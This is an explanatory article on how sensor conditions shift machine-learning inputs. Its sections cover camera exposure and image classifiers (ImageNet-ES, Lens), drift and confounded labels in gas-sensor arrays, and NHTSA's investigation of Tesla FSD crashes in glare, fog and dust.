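Training on the photographs raised accuracy on ImageNet-ES by 6.2 points, even though the test used camera settings absent from training. Digital augmentation raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by about as much but slightly lowered it on the real photographs. *ImageNet-sES* (Kim, Baek and Kim, 2026) repeated the experiment with 800 training pictures and found nearly the same gain from photographs, 5.8 points.

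The photographs helped only slightly with digital corruptions, by 0.8 points in the original experiment and 0.9 in the repeat. The benefit was also inconsistent. When Baek and colleagues combined the photographs with simple colour edits, accuracy on ImageNet-C was 0.3 points lower than with the colour edits alone.

The 6.2 points are a minimum for the recoverable loss, because a thousand pictures are very few for teaching a network to cope with new conditions. Larger models' results on the same photographs suggest that much more was recoverable.

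### Whether an input is in or out of the distribution

Out-of-distribution detection flags inputs on which a model may be unreliable. A detector scores how familiar each input looks and rejects any that score below a threshold. The simplest score is the probability that the model gives to its top answer, so a picture classified as a dog with 95% probability counts as more familiar than one classified with 30%. Newer detectors such as ViM also use the features that the network computes before producing its answer.

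Researchers have mostly developed these detectors for pictures that belong to none of the model's classes, such as close-ups of textures. Baek and colleagues compared the scores of ordinary Tiny-ImageNet pictures, textures and their own ImageNet-ES photographs. The scores clearly separated the ordinary pictures from the textures, but those of the ImageNet-ES photographs ranged from fully familiar to fully unfamiliar. The model gets many of these photographs right and many wrong, so a detector would have to accept some and reject others to remove the errors without discarding the correct answers.

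In 2023, Averly and Chao proposed an alternative definition, under which a detector should accept an input if the model classifies it correctly and reject it otherwise. By this standard, the simple probability score worked better than ViM on the photographs. ViM's scores rose rapidly at settings where the model's accuracy approached zero, so it tended to accept photographs that the model had misclassified. ViM did best on pictures of unknown objects, but none of the five detectors was good at both tasks.

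These results count against treating "in distribution" and "out of distribution" as properties of a single picture. P and Q are distributions, and the same input can occur under both, just as a reading of 0.1 could come from the sensor with the offset or the one without it. A score can rank pictures by how unusual they are, but the right threshold depends on what the detector is for. Under the model-specific definition, the same dark photograph can be in distribution for DINOv2-g and out of distribution for ResNet-50. That definition suits a car's poor-visibility monitor better, since a slightly foggy road matters only if the system is likely to make errors on it.

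### Printed pictures under six kinds of lighting

A screen produces its own light, so room lighting has a limited effect on how it looks, whereas most real objects only reflect light. In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) therefore printed the 1,000 test pictures on A4 sheets of matt plastic and photographed them under six combinations of left and right lamp brightness. They used the same 27 manual settings and five automatic shots as before. The resulting collection, ImageNet-ES-Diverse, has 192,000 photographs.

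Across twelve models, average accuracy with automatic exposure was 34.2% on this set, compared with 59.8% on the photographs of the screen. ResNet-50 fell to 17.6% and DINOv2-g to 62.8%. Automatic exposure gave higher accuracy than the average manual setting for every model, whereas on the screen it had given lower accuracy for most of them. It may have done poorly there partly because a glowing screen in a dark room is an unusual subject for automatic exposure.

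Training on photographs again helped by a similar amount. Kim and colleagues raised ResNet-50's accuracy across this collection's manual settings from 12.3% to 17.6%, but the model still misclassified more than four in five pictures.

### Choosing camera settings for the model

Baek, Han and colleagues also proposed Lens, a method that adjusts the camera instead of the model. The camera photographs the same scene at several settings, the model classifies every photograph, and Lens keeps the model's most confident answer. This needs no labels or training.

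| Average accuracy of twelve models | Screen | Printed pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic exposure | 59.8% | 34.2% |
| Best single setting for all models and scenes | 73.4% | 58.3% |
| Lens | 85.6% | 59.8% |
| Best setting for each model and picture | 95.4% | 77.3% |

The last row is an upper limit that is unreachable in practice, because choosing the best setting for each picture requires knowing the right answer. It also benefits from luck, since the model has 27 chances at every picture, which is probably partly why it exceeds the models' average on the original pictures (90.7%). On the printed pictures, Lens was only 1.5 points better than a well-chosen fixed setting, so most of the improvement there came from abandoning automatic exposure. The fixed setting had an advantage, however, because it was chosen using the test labels.

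Taking all 27 photographs of a scene took 2.4 seconds. Using only the 18 fastest settings cut this to 0.16 seconds and hardly changed accuracy on the pictures shown on the screen. On the printed pictures, however, ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 34.6% to 25.1%, presumably because paper in dim light needs the longer exposures that the fast version leaves out.

A model can be confident and wrong, so its confidence is an imperfect guide to the best photograph. In *Measurement Plasticity*, Im, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead used a version of CLIP to pick the five photographs whose internal features most resembled those of ordinary ImageNet pictures, then took a vote among the model's most confident predictions on them. On the screen photographs, the standard CLIP model reached 49.0% with automatic exposure and 82.5% with Lens, while the new method reached 87.9%. On the printed pictures, the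 figures were 37.7%, 61.1% and 67.3%. The method suits scenes that stay still long enough for several exposures, such as those at an inspection station.

Results on solid objects are less encouraging. *SenseShift6D* (Han, Yoon et al., 2025) tested models that estimate an object's position and orientation from a colour image and a depth map. Its data cover six household objects photographed with 13 exposure times, 9 levels of amplification, 4 depth-sensor modes and 5 light levels. Choosing the best settings for each scene raised the score of pretrained models by 16.2 points. A practical method, which chose settings by how consistent the model's estimates were, achieved only a small part of that gain. Even models trained on the same six objects against the same background remained sensitive to the settings.

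Hyung-Sin Kim's group at Seoul National University took part in all of these camera studies, and both photograph collections used the same camera model, so the size of the gains on other cameras is uncertain.

### Losses that retraining cannot repair

Better camera settings can prevent information loss that retraining cannot undo. Suppose each pixel can record at most 10,000 photons, and two neighbouring pixels receive 12,000 and 15,000 from different parts of a white dog. The camera records 10,000 for both, so the boundary between those parts is lost. With a quarter of the exposure time, the counts are 3,000 and 3,750, and the difference is more than ten times the photon noise in either count.

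The same applies in the dark. Exposing for a hundred times as long would bring back the object that disappeared in the noise at 100 photons per pixel, with all its detail, but raising the ISO would not.

Retraining does not change the distribution Q, so it cannot bring the error below m_Q, the minimum for Q. Changing the camera settings changes Q and can lower m_Q. It can also reduce the recoverable loss by making the photographs look more like the training pictures, so we cannot tell from an improvement in accuracy how much came from each effect.

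Comparing two models puts an upper limit on how much error information loss can explain. ResNet-50 and DINOv2-g classified the same automatic-exposure photographs of the screen, and DINOv2-g was right on 84.3% of them, so most of the photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong must still have contained enough information to classify them. Information loss can account for at most about 16 points of ResNet-50's error, and a better model could recover the rest of its 54-point drop. For the printed pictures, the same reasoning gives a looser limit of 37 points.

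Im and colleagues instead argue that adaptation after capture fails because automatic exposure has already lost information. They cite an experiment in which they gave seven adaptation methods extra copies of each photograph with altered brightness and colour. On the screen photographs, this lowered accuracy for all seven, by 0.3 to 8.1 points. The result shows that random edits are no substitute for a second exposure, but not that the information was missing. DINOv2-g's score suggests that most of it was still there.

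Quickly adapting the model also worked poorly in the Lens study. Baek, Han and colleagues tried three methods that adjust a network's internal scaling to unlabelled photographs as they arrive. These lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on the screen photographs from 39.2% to between 30.7% and 34.2%, while Lens raised it to 73.8%. However, this comparison does not include full retraining on labelled photographs.

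### Whether simulated corruptions predict results on real changes

The training experiments suggest that resistance to simulated damage carries over poorly to a real camera. Strong digital augmentation improved scores by 6.4 points on ImageNet-C but not at all on ImageNet-ES. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern twice, with gains of 6.8 and 4.1 points on ImageNet-C and changes of less than 0.2 points on the two photograph collections. However, a ResNet-50 trained with the same augmentations throughout a much larger run scored 53.3% with automatic exposure, compared with 32.2% for the ordinary version. It was also trained on more classes of pictures, so the augmentation may not explain the difference.

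Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, studied the question on a larger scale, with 204 models and 213 test conditions. They wanted to separate robustness from general accuracy, since the two usually improve together. They plotted the accuracy of 78 standard models on the original test set against their accuracy on a shifted one and fitted a curve β. The effective robustness of a model f is the amount by which it beats that curve:

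ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_original(f))

If standard models that score 80% on the original pictures typically score 68% on the shifted ones, a model that scores 80% on the originals and 72% on the shifted pictures has an effective robustness of 4 percentage points.

The team measured effective robustness for corruptions and for real pictures, including the rebuilt ImageNet test set of Recht and colleagues. Across models that had extra data or special training for robustness, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with that on the rebuilt set. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05. Some individual corruptions, such as blur and brightness changes, predicted robustness better than the average, but training on them did not make models robust on the new pictures.

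Only training on larger and more varied collections helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. The best model reduced the expected loss of accuracy on the rebuilt set from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Another model, trained on 300 million pictures, showed no gain. Taori and colleagues also trained networks on portions of the usual ImageNet training set, from 1/32 of it to all of it. More pictures raised accuracy on both test sets but left effective robustness unchanged, as one would expect when the added data come from the same P.

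The rebuilt ImageNet set is a weak test of whether performance on simulated fog predicts performance on real fog, though, because its pictures differ from the originals mainly in how they were selected rather than in weather or camera settings. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) made a closer comparison in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They trained models on the Cityscapes collection to label every pixel of a street scene, then tested them on the 15 standard corruptions at medium severity and on real photographs taken at night and in rain, snow and fog. The models' average score on the corruptions had a correlation of 0.76 with their score on the real photographs.

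| Simulated corruption | Real condition | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

The brightness corruption makes pictures lighter, so it is not surprising that it failed to predict results at night. The fog result is more concerning, because simulated frost predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did.

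The correlations of 0.76 and 0.24 are compatible because Agnihotri and colleagues compared raw scores, which rise together when one model is better overall than another, while Taori and colleagues removed that effect first. A corruption benchmark can therefore help an engineer choose among existing models for bad weather, but it is much weaker evidence that a training method which raises the benchmark score will also help on real pictures.

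Simulation works better when it imitates a particular camera. Kim and colleagues trained a separate image-translation network for each of 128 combinations of lighting and settings, using 200 pictures per combination, then used the networks to simulate photographs of new pictures. Training ResNet-50 on the simulated photographs raised its accuracy on ImageNet-ES by 5.1 points, nearly as much as the 5.8 points from training on real photographs. On the more varied printed pictures, the gains were 3.7 points with simulated photographs and 5.3 with real ones.

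## Gas sensors that age over three years

Sensor drift is a gradual change in a sensor's response to the same stimulus, caused by ageing or contamination. Engineers usually cannot restore an ageing gas sensor to its original state, whereas they can change a camera's settings between pictures. Much of the research on drift concerns electronic noses, which are arrays of inexpensive gas sensors connected to a classifier that identifies the gas.

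### How a metal-oxide sensor works and why it drifts

The sensing part is a thin layer of a metal oxide, such as tin dioxide, on a small heater. In clean air, oxygen sticks to the hot surface and captures electrons from the oxide, which raises the oxide's resistance. A gas such as ethanol reacts with this oxygen, which releases the electrons and lowers the resistance. When clean air returns, the resistance rises towards its starting value, called the baseline.

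Many gases have this effect, so a single sensor cannot distinguish a little of one gas from a lot of another. An array combines sensors that differ in how strongly they respond to each gas. Suppose ethanol changes sensor 1's reading 2.5 times as much as sensor 2's, and acetone changes it 1.6 times as much. A classifier can then separate the two gases at any concentration with a threshold ratio of 2.05, provided both sensors' responses grow in proportion to concentration. If sensor 1 later loses 30% of its sensitivity, the ratio for ethanol falls to 1.75 and the classifier reports acetone. The loss has changed which gas a given ratio indicates, just as the constant offset changed what a reading meant in the simple sensor example.

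Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues (2021), in *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations*, attribute most drift to ageing, in which the sensor's surface reorganises, and poisoning, in which molecules from earlier gases bind to the surface, some permanently and others for a long time. In the recordings they studied, the sensors nearest the centre of the gas stream drifted most, which suggests that exposure to the gases was a cause. Badawi, Ayhan and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Gas Vapor Leaks Using Uncalibrated Sensors*, call ageing and poisoning first-order drift. They call the effects of changes in temperature and humidity, which alter the readings but leave the sensor intact, second-order drift.

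### Sixteen sensors and six gases

The standard test of drift comes from Vergara, Vembu and colleagues (2012), in *Chemical gas sensor drift compensation using classifier ensembles*. Their laboratory in San Diego exposed the same 16 metal-oxide sensors, four each of four commercial types, to ethanol, ethylene, ammonia, acetaldehyde, acetone and toluene at many concentrations. According to *Chemical gas sensor array dataset* (Fonollosa, Rodríguez-Luján and Huerta, 2015), the sensors sat in a sealed 60 ml chamber with their heaters at a constant voltage, and each measurement consisted of 50 seconds of dry air, 100 seconds of gas and 200 seconds of clean air.

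The team reduced each sensor's response to eight numbers, or features. Two describe the size of the change in resistance, one of them relative to the baseline. The other six describe how quickly the resistance rose and fell. To calculate them, the team passed the resistance x through a filter,

y[k] = (1 − α) · y[k−1] + α · (x[k] − x[k−1])

and recorded the highest value of y during the rise and the lowest during the fall, for α = 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. A small α gives a filter with a longer memory. Sixteen sensors with eight features each give 128 numbers per measurement, and there are 13,910 measurements in ten batches.

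The usual description of the data as covering 36 months does not match the published dates. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's page for the *Gas Sensor Array Drift Dataset* (2012) gives January 2007 to February 2011, which is 50 calendar months. A later version, *Gas Sensor Array Drift at Different Concentrations* (2013), gives January 2008 to February 2011, which is 38. The batches are in a known order, but their exact calendar dates are unclear. They have month numbers from 1 to 36, so if month 36 was February 2011 and the numbering skips no months, month 1 was March 2008. Only 23 of the 36 numbered months contain measurements, and the last two of these are months 30 and 36.

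### Accuracy from batch to batch

Badawi and colleagues trained a neural network on batches 1 and 2 and tested it on the other eight. They also list results for support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, trained on the same two batches.

| Batch | Months | Measurements | Of which toluene | Neural network | Support vector machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 | 445 | 74 | training | training |
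| 2 | 3–4, 8–10 | 1,244 | 5 | training | training |
| 3 | 11–13 | 1,586 | 0 | 98.6% | 87.8% |
| 4 | 14–15 | 161 | 0 | 83.8% | 90.6% |
| 5 | 16 | 197 | 0 | 99.5% | 72.1% |
| 6 | 17–20 | 2,300 | 467 | 74.9% | 44.5% |
| 7 | 21 | 3,613 | 568 | 59.8% | 42.5% |
| 8 | 22–23 | 294 | 18 | 34.0% | 29.9% |
| 9 | 24, 30 | 470 | 101 | 31.6% | 59.8% |
| 10 | 36 | 3,600 | 600 | 47.3% | 39.7% |

The network does worse on batch 4 than on batch 5, and better on batch 10 than on the two batches before it. These differences are too large to be chance, even though batch 4 is small. Which batches are hard also depends on the kind of classifier. On batch 9, the support vector machines score 28 points higher than the network, so the scores in the table do not reflect only how far the sensors have aged.

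Part of the unevenness comes from the changing mix of gases across batches. Toluene makes up less than 5% of the training measurements and is absent from batches 3 to 5, then makes up a fifth of batch 6. Some of the drop in batch 6 may therefore come from the return of a gas that was rare in the training data. The sensor array was also exposed to other chemicals between batches, and the time between exposures varied. Warner, Devaraj and Miikkulainen (2020), in *Using context to make gas classifiers robust to sensor drift*, left toluene out because of its uneven presence and trained separate networks on single batches. Averaged over all pairs of batches, accuracy still fell as the time between training and testing grew.

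Nearly all of the lost accuracy appears to be recoverable. The UCI page lists accuracies of 98.9% to 100% on the first nine batches for classifiers trained and tested within a single batch, with each tenth of the batch tested in turn after training on the rest. The old sensors' readings therefore still distinguished the gases, provided the classifier had labelled examples from the same period. Even without such examples, another of Badawi and colleagues' networks, trained on both real and artificial readings, scored 62.3% on batch 8 and 63.2% on batch 9.

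### Recalibration with known gases

The most direct remedy is to measure a known gas again and correct for the difference. If a reference gas used to read 10 on sensor 1 and now reads 7, multiplying that sensor's readings by 10/7 corrects the loss of sensitivity, provided the loss is the same for every gas. The classifier can stay as it is. *Calibration transfer and drift counteraction in chemical sensor arrays using direct standardization* (Fonollosa, Fernandez and colleagues, 2016) applies this idea to a whole array, using a small number of samples to find a transformation that makes present signals match the sensors' past behaviour.

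Poisoning may weaken the response to one gas more than to another, so a single reference gas may not be enough. Each extra reference adds to the cost, because a skilled operator has to prepare the samples under controlled conditions. Even a few references may be impractical for a device that runs unattended in a factory or on a drone.

The alternative is to retrain the classifier on the new labelled samples. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-Robust Lightweight Deep Learning on Open Gas Sensor Benchmarks*, tested this with a network of about 6 kilobytes, small enough for portable equipment. Trained only on batch 1, the network averaged 38.7% on batches 2 to 10. Further training with labels for 20% of each new batch raised this to 47.9%, and an established drift-correction method with the same labels reached 49.5%. With only five splits of the data, neither gain could have reached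 the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Those gains are small, given that training and testing on the same batch gives about 99% accuracy. One possible reason is that the retraining also penalised the network for disagreeing with a copy trained on batch 1, whose answers were often wrong by then. The test measurements also came from the last 30% of each batch, whereas the within-batch figures come from a mix of early and late measurements.

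### Combining classifiers from different periods

Vergara and colleagues instead kept the old classifiers and let them vote. Warner and colleagues describe the rule. To classify a measurement from batch T, one trains a separate classifier on each earlier batch, from 1 to T−1, and gives each gas the score

score(gas) = β₁ · v₁(gas) + … + β_{T−1} · v_{T−1}(gas)

Here vᵢ(gas) is 1 if classifier i votes for that gas and 0 otherwise, and βᵢ is classifier i's accuracy on batch T−1. The prediction is the gas with the highest score. The rule assumes that the next batch will most resemble the latest labelled one. It needs labels from every earlier batch, but none from the batch being classified.

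Weighting votes by accuracy can let several outdated classifiers outvote a current one. Suppose three classifiers have accuracies of 50%, 60% and 99% on the latest labelled batch. If the two older ones vote for ethanol and the newest for acetone, ethanol wins by 1.10 to 0.99. *Metal Oxide Gas Sensor Drift Compensation Using a Two-Dimensional Classifier Ensemble* describes a variant that makes the weights inversely proportional to the expected error. Errors of 50%, 40% and 1% would give weights of 2, 2.5 and 100, so the newest classifier would win. Its weight may be too high, however, because it trained on the same batch that determines the weights.

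Warner and colleagues repeated the method with five gases. The ensemble of support vector machines averaged 76.4% on batches 3 to 10, ranging from 93.4% on batch 8 to 55.1% on batch 10. An ensemble of neural networks averaged 84.0%. A single network trained on all the earlier batches together averaged 86.9%, so the voting scheme was not the best use of the old labels. The team then added a component that processes one labelled example of each gas from every earlier batch, in order, and summarises how the sensors have been changing. This raised the average to 88.2%, mostly by improving results on the later batches, which had more earlier batches to learn from.

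### Aligning old and new readings without new labels

Domain adaptation adjusts a model to a new distribution for which labels are scarce or missing. The simplest form here is to subtract each batch's average from its readings, which removes any drift that adds the same amount to every measurement in the batch. Zheng and Paiva (2021) tried this in *Assessing Machine Learning Approaches to Address IoT Sensor Drift* with a classifier trained on batch 1. Accuracy stayed at 70–75% up to batch 6 but was much lower afterwards.

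Subtracting each batch's average can cause classification errors when the proportions of the gases change. Suppose one gas reads 0 and another reads 10. In a batch with equal amounts of both, the average is 5 and the corrected readings are −5 and +5. If a later batch contains 80% of the first gas, the average is 2 and the corrected readings are −2 and +8, even though the sensor has not drifted. The first gas is then closer to a threshold at 0, so noise pushes its readings across more often. The proportions change considerably in this dataset, with ethylene rising from 1% of batch 6 to 21% of batch 7.

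Other methods try to align the readings gas by gas. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Attention-Based Multi-Source Domain Adaptation Framework for Drift Compensation*, use the classifier's own predictions for this. A new reading that the classifier considers 70% likely to be ethanol counts with weight 0.7 towards the new ethanol average and with the remaining 0.3 towards the other gases. Training then reduces

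D = (1/K) · Σ ‖old average for gas k − new average for gas k‖²

where K is the number of gases and the averages are of the features that the network computes. At the same time, training keeps the classifier accurate on the old labelled data. With labels from batches 1 and 2 only, the method averaged 83.2% on the later batches. Badawi and colleagues' uncorrected network averaged 66.2% from the same labels, although the two networks also differ in design. On Zhang and colleagues' own data, collected over 30 months, the average was 94.0%.

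This approach is weak because it relies on predictions that drift may already have made wrong. If the classifier mistakes most new ethanol readings for acetone, training will align them with the old acetone readings and reinforce the error. Zheng and Paiva found a similar problem with self-training, which adds the classifier's most confident predictions to the training data as if they were true labels. Even with a confidence threshold of 99%, self-training did worse than leaving the classifier unchanged. Two alignment methods did help in their tests, but the results depended strongly on settings they had chosen using the test labels, which a user in the field would not have. In Kim, Shin and colleagues' study, a version that used predicted labels instead of real ones averaged 37.5%, slightly below the uncorrected network.

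| Method | Labels used | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, uncorrected (Kim, Shin and colleagues) | batch 1 | 38.7% |
| The same, retrained on predicted labels | batch 1 | 37.5% |
| The same, retrained on fresh labels | batch 1 and 20% of the new batch | 47.9% |
| Larger network, uncorrected (Badawi and colleagues) | batches 1–2 | 66.2% |
| Alignment gas by gas (Zhang and colleagues) | batches 1–2 | 83.2% |
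| Ensemble of support vector machines, five gases (Warner and colleagues) | all earlier batches | 76.4% |
| Single network, five gases (Warner and colleagues) | all earlier batches | 86.9% |
| Small network, uncorrected (Kim, Shin and colleagues) | all earlier batches | 89.0% |
| The same, retrained on fresh labels | all earlier batches and 20% of the new one | 97.3% |

The amount and age of the labelled data matter more here than the choice of method. The small network gained 50 points when it was trained on all the earlier batches instead of just the first. These batches show how the sensors changed over time, but collecting them requires presenting known gases to the sensors for years.

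Alignment needs no new labels, but most versions first need a set of unlabelled readings from the new period. Dong, Li and Yajima (2026), in *Sensor Drift Compensation via Olfactory system and Reservoir Computing*, avoid that delay with a network, modelled on the olfactory system, that adjusts after every reading. It too learns from its own predictions. It beats the original ensemble in their comparison, but they report results only for each method's best-performing gas, so the comparison does not show how well the network identifies all six gases.

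### When drift gives away the answer

Drift can also make a classifier look better than it is. Suppose a laboratory measures ethanol only in March, when the sensor's baseline is 10, and acetone only in June, when it has drifted to 12. A classifier can tell these measurements apart by checking whether the baseline is above 11, ignoring the sensor's response to the gas. If the laboratory tests it on a random fifth of the measurements, they come from the same two months and the classifier scores 100%. By September the baseline is 13, and the classifier labels both gases acetone.

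Dennler and colleagues found this problem in another popular dataset from the same San Diego group. Fonollosa, Rodríguez-Luján and colleagues (2015), in *Dataset from chemical gas sensor array in turbulent wind tunnel*, describe 18,000 measurements of ten gases with 72 sensors over 16 months. The recording times in the file names show that the laboratory measured the gases in separate blocks, often weeks apart, and never alternated them from one trial to the next.

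In each trial, the gas entered the tunnel after 20 seconds. Dennler's team trained a classifier on just the first tenth of a second, when the sensors had been exposed only to clean air. It identified the upcoming gas with 94.3% accuracy, compared with about 10% for guessing. Subtracting each sensor's starting value, a common correction, reduced accuracy to chance at the start of the trial. Within five seconds, accuracy was clearly above chance again, because the baseline's movement during a trial had also changed over the months.

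The team then looked for the part of the data that drift affected least. They kept three gases that the laboratory had measured close together in time, dropped the sensor that drifted most and switched to a more stable group of sensors. After they subtracted the starting values, accuracy stayed near the chance level of 33% until the gas arrived, then rose to slightly above 60%. It had reached nearly 100% on the full dataset, which has ten gases. The chosen sensors stood to one side of the gas stream, which may explain some of the difference. Dennler and colleagues list 17 publications whose results the problem may have inflated. They also credit the dataset's creators, one of whom co-wrote the critique, with publishing the raw recordings and times that made the discovery possible.

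### Whether the 36-month data have the same problem

Fonollosa, Rodríguez-Luján and Huerta write that the gases in the 36-month dataset entered the chamber in random order. This offers only limited reassurance, because the original paper on the wind-tunnel data also described the order as random. The batch counts show that gas and time are linked at least over longer periods, since none of the measurements from months 11 to 16 are of toluene. Nobody can repeat Dennler's test on the published files, because they omit the time of each measurement and the raw signal from before the gas arrived.

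The risk depends on how researchers split the data. If they mix all the batches and test on a random sample, a classifier can use signs of the sensors' age to rule out toluene. If the laboratory measured each gas in blocks within a batch, the within-batch scores of around 99% would also be too high and would overstate how much of the loss fresh labels can recover. Tests on later batches are much safer, because a link between gas and date in the training months is unlikely to hold in later months. A classifier that learned such a link would do worse on those tests, so some of the decline that researchers attribute to drift could come from the schedule of the early measurements. The average of 89.0% for a network trained on all earlier batches is therefore stronger evidence that most of the loss is recoverable than the within-batch scores are.

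To avoid the problem in new datasets, Dennler and colleagues recommend measuring a reference gas at short intervals, randomising the order of the gases and recording the exact times. Wörner, Eimler and Pein-Hackelbusch (2025), in *Long-term drift behavior in metal oxide gas sensor arrays*, followed part of this advice. They measured the same three substances on each of 39 days over a year and published the raw signals with times. Because every substance was measured each day, a classifier cannot use slow drift over the year to identify them. But they also used the same order each day, from ethanol first to 2-phenylethanol last, to limit influences other than long-term drift. If the sensors change in a regular way during a day, a classifier could still use that change to identify the substance. Training on the early months and testing on the later ones would not expose the error, because the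 order is the same in both.

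## Driver-assistance cameras in glare, fog and dust

When a car turns towards a low sun or enters a fog bank, its camera images can stop showing the road clearly within seconds. Software that steers from these images then has to cope with their poor quality or warn the driver in time to take over. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) warns drivers in time. Despite its name, FSD is a driver-assistance system, so the driver has to supervise it and intervene when necessary.

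### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024, after four crashes in which a Tesla with FSD switched on had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. According to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), one of the cars struck and killed a pedestrian, and another crash reportedly injured someone. On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which involves more technical testing. The figures for that stage come from NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

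| | October 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles covered (estimate) | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Crashes | 4 | 9 |
| Injury incidents | 1 | 2 |
| People injured | 1 | 1 |
| People killed | 1 | 1 |

News reports differ on the casualties. Just Auto reports two injury crashes besides the fatal one, while Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports one death and one injury. Both figures probably come from the 2026 column, which lists two injury incidents but only one injured person. The agency may have also counted the fatal crash as an injury incident.

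The count of nine is probably too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for parts of the period. The agency is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

Even a complete count would not give a crash rate, which also requires the distance cars drove with FSD in poor visibility. The agency has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not for a breakdown by visibility. Crash reports also don't show how often FSD warned a driver in time, because there is usually no crash to report when a warning succeeds.

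### The alleged defect

In 2024 the agency described the possible defect broadly, as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. Since March 2026 it has described the alleged defect more narrowly, as a failure of FSD's degradation detection system, the software that is meant to detect when the cameras' view is impaired and alert the driver. Under this definition, whether a car may have the defect depends on whether it warns the driver early enough, regardless of how well it drives in fog or whether it avoids a crash.

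NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear, so not all bad weather counts. Wipers can clear ordinary rain, headlights can compensate for darkness, and changing the exposure can compensate for some bright lights.

Tesla developed the detection system in mid-2021, when it began removing radar from its cars and relying on cameras alone. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla submitted the required report on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection system the next day. When the agency upgraded the investigation, it still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

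In the crashes that NHTSA had reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla estimated that the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time.

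On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by 12 August. It later extended the deadline for eight of the answers to 23 September, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). Tesla's answers do not seem to have been made public. On 5 December 2026, an AI-generated article on a Chinese news site, *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), still gave no outcome for the investigation.

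NHTSA has not established a defect. It typically completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, according to Electrek, so this one would end by September 2027. The agency then either closes the case or seeks a recall.

Much of Tesla's technical defence may stay confidential. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the answers it had marked secret permanently, arguing that competitors could use them. These included explanations of what FSD can do in reduced visibility. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) confirms that one later answer has no public version. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, raise a similar problem with redactions in the federal crash records.

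### Whether the image still showed the obstacle

A driver-assistance system can miss a car in fog for three reasons. The fog may have hidden the car from the camera, the model may not have learned to recognise cars in foggy images, or the software may have failed to detect that its images had become unreliable. Each problem has a different remedy, and the public documents deal mainly with the third problem.

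Fog scatters light, so an object's contrast with its surroundings shrinks with distance:

contrast at distance d = contrast close up · e^(−d/L)

Here L depends on the density of the fog. Suppose L is 25 metres, so people can see somewhat less than 100 metres, and a stopped car has a contrast of 50% close up. A driver at 65 miles per hour who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 104 metres to stop. At that distance the car's contrast is 0.8%, slightly less than the photon noise in a pixel that collects 10,000 photons. Averaging over the pixels that the car covers would still reveal it in perfectly even fog. But in an ordinary picture with 256 brightness levels, the car and the fog differ by only about one level, and patches of thicker and thinner fog could easily hide that difference.

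At 30 miles per hour the stopping distance is about 33 metres, and at that distance the contrast is 13%. In the same fog, the image now contains the information the car needs in time to stop. Slowing down can therefore compensate for lost information, provided the software recognises the fog early enough. 试驾备忘录 reports that in November 2026 Tesla adjusted FSD's speed control for bad weather in version 15.

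Glare can be worse than fog. If the sun saturates a group of pixels, the image loses any car in that area, and retraining the model cannot recover it.

The crash videos could help separate these causes. If people or another model can find the missed vehicle in the recorded images, the images contained enough information to detect it. The agency has asked for the videos with and without annotations, but the public documents do not establish what was visible in the images from any of the nine crashes.

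### Why a huge fleet can have few examples

The documents do not attribute the crashes to gaps in training data either. In July the agency asked how many training and test examples showed fog, glare or dust, but it was asking about two updates, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, which appear to be part of the detection system rather than the model that drives the car.

Tesla has an advantage over the developers in the earlier cases because it can collect images from the roads its customers drive on. The training distribution P can then be close to the deployment distribution Q. In a post that NHTSA quotes, Tesla wrote that its fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, and that FSD can therefore react safely to any scenario, however rare.

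An illustrative calculation shows why this does not follow. Tesla's figure amounts to about 75 billion miles a year. The other rates here are assumptions, not measurements:

- One mile in 100,000 has glare, fog or dust thick enough to hide a car ahead. That leaves 750,000 miles a year.
- On one in 1,000 of those miles, there is also a stopped vehicle in the lane. That leaves 750 encounters.
- The encounters divide evenly among 250 combinations of obscuring condition, time of day, type of road and type of vehicle. That leaves three examples of each.

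If the model failed in one out of ten encounters of a particular kind, three examples would have only a 27% chance of including a failure. The number of examples available for training could be much smaller, since a company is unlikely to upload and label everything its cars record.

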